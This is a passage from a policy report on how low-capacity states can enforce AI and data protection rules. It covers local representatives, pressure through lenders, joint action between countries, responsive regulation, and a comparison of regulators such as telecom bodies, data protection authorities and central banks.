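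A local representative gives the agency somebody to question and serve with legal papers. Mauritius requires one from any organisation abroad that uses equipment in Mauritius to process personal data. A provider whose model runs on a server elsewhere could argue that it uses no such equipment, so an AI law should instead require a representative from any provider whose system affects people in the country. A representative with no money cannot pay a fine, and few people would take the job if it made them criminally liable for the company. Nigeria detained an executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2024 after he had travelled there to discuss compliance, which may make other companies reluctant to appoint a representative.

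Pressure through local customers is more promising. If the provider of the trader's scoring model ignores a request for records, the regulator can order the lenders to stop using it. Parliament could also allow a milder step, in which the regulator makes lenders pay their fees into a blocked account until the provider allows a test. If five lenders each pay $3,000 a month, this would withhold $15,000 a month from the provider. The statute would have to protect the lenders from breach-of-contract claims. The provider might also switch off the model, so lenders should have another way to assess applicants.

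A government can also order phone operators to block a service, as Nigeria did with Twitter for seven months from June 2021. Blocking hurts users more than the company, and ministers who can block a lending app can use the same power against critics. It makes sense mainly for outright fraud, and a judge should have to approve it.

Public contracts let the state hold back part of the price in case a system fails. Suppose an education ministry buys a program for $500,000 and withholds 10 percent for two years. If the program sends children to the wrong schools in that time, the ministry already has $50,000, and the company, not the government, has to go to court to get it. The contract should let the overseer decide whether the ministry may release the money, since a ministry that chose a bad program may prefer to say that it works.

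Joint action matters because a company will leave a country before it pays more than the market is worth. A provider that earns $40,000 a year in a small country and expects to stay five years will spend no more than about $200,000 on fines and changes to its model. Five such countries acting together could threaten it with a loss of $1 million. Nigeria could risk Meta's departure because its case covered more than 60 million users, but most states with thin regulatory capacity have much smaller markets.

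Cooperation between data protection authorities has been slow. When WhatsApp changed its privacy policy in 2021, South Africa's regulator took the matter to the Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide forum of such authorities. Discussions were still under way when Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson published their report the next year. A modest form of joint action may work better. Several agencies could ask a provider in the same week for the same documents, choosing ones it has already written for European customers. Refusing would save the provider little work, and it would have to refuse every agency.

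### Advice first, penalties later

In 1992 Ian Ayres, an American law professor, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed responsive regulation. The regulator begins with advice and persuasion. If a firm does not cooperate, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, and finally prosecution or the loss of a licence. If the firm starts to comply, the regulator becomes lenient again. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. Firms accept advice partly because they know that refusing it can lead to penalties.

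The approach can save a small agency a lot of work. Suppose 200 lenders must give written reasons for every refusal, and the agency has two officials who each work 220 days a year.

| Action | Lenders | Days each | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter explaining the duty | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Formal warning | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Inspection | 15 | 10 | 150 |
| Penalty case | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| **Total** | | | **435** |

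The two officials could finish this in a year. Inspecting all 200 lenders at the start would take 2,000 days.

The calculation assumes that the agency can tell who is complying. This is realistic when lenders must give written reasons, because an official can read a sample of the letters. But a lender can sincerely report that a biased model is fair, so to detect bias the agency would need to inspect a few lenders at random every year, including some that gave good answers.

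Responsive regulation also needs a penalty at every level. An agency that cannot impose fines, like Zimbabwe's, has to go to court as soon as a lender ignores the second letter. Kenya's commissioner can fine a firm before going to court. In December 2022 the commissioner fined the phone maker Oppo 5 million shillings, the most the law allows, for failing to comply with an enforcement notice. The agency must also keep a file on each firm, or a new official may start over with a first letter to a firm that has already had several.

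Ayres and Braithwaite would have a regulator relent after a company has changed its behaviour. Nigeria's data protection commission describes its settlement with Meta as remediation, but it cancelled its orders in exchange for a promise.

Some AI developers need little pressure to cooperate with an assessment. When Eticas assessed thirteen systems in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, the teams willingly handed over documents, code and data. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that a team that followed every recommendation earned no certificate and no advantage in winning contracts. A regulator could reward such teams cheaply by publishing a list of systems that have passed an assessment, and ministries could buy from that list first.

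An agency should not start with advice when delay could kill people. If a clinic's X-ray software misses a third of tuberculosis cases, the agency should suspend it the same day and talk to the company afterwards.

### How the four hosts compare at each step

| Step | Telecom or multi-utility regulator | Data protection authority | Sector regulator | New AI body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding violations | Measures networks; gets few complaints about AI | Complaints and registers; seldom tests models | Regular reports from the firms it supervises | Inspections in any field, once it has staff |
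| Power over the offender | Operators, unless parliament adds others | Most organisations that hold personal data | Firms it licenses; weak over its own ministry | Whatever the AI law covers |
| Sanction | Licence conditions and large fines | Often small fines; orders to stop using data | Can halt a product or restrict a licence | Depends on the new law |
| Courts | Judges have seen telecom appeals | Few precedents in most countries | Usually the longest record | None |
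| Collection | Operators have assets and need to renew licences | Hard against small or foreign firms | Central banks can often deduct fines from a bank's account | Hard, with no licence to withhold |

A central bank or a telecom regulator is strongest at the later steps of enforcement, but mainly against its own licensees. The MTN fine is good evidence of what a telecom regulator can collect from an operator, but it doesn't show that the regulator could collect from a hospital. A data protection authority has power over many more organisations but is weakest at collecting fines. A new AI body could be the best at finding faults in models, but it would have to build the capacity for every step after that.

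In the trader's case, the data protection authority could fine the lender for copying her contact list, but the lender might not pay, and suing to collect a $20,000 fine may cost more than the fine is worth. The central bank could solve this without reopening the case by refusing to renew the lender's licence until it pays. Parliament would need to add one clause to the banking law, and could add the same clause to the laws on telecom, insurance and medicines licences. A data protection authority or a new AI body could then collect fines from almost any licensed firm in the country. The agency would still need a court to collect from schools, welfare offices and small unlicensed businesses.
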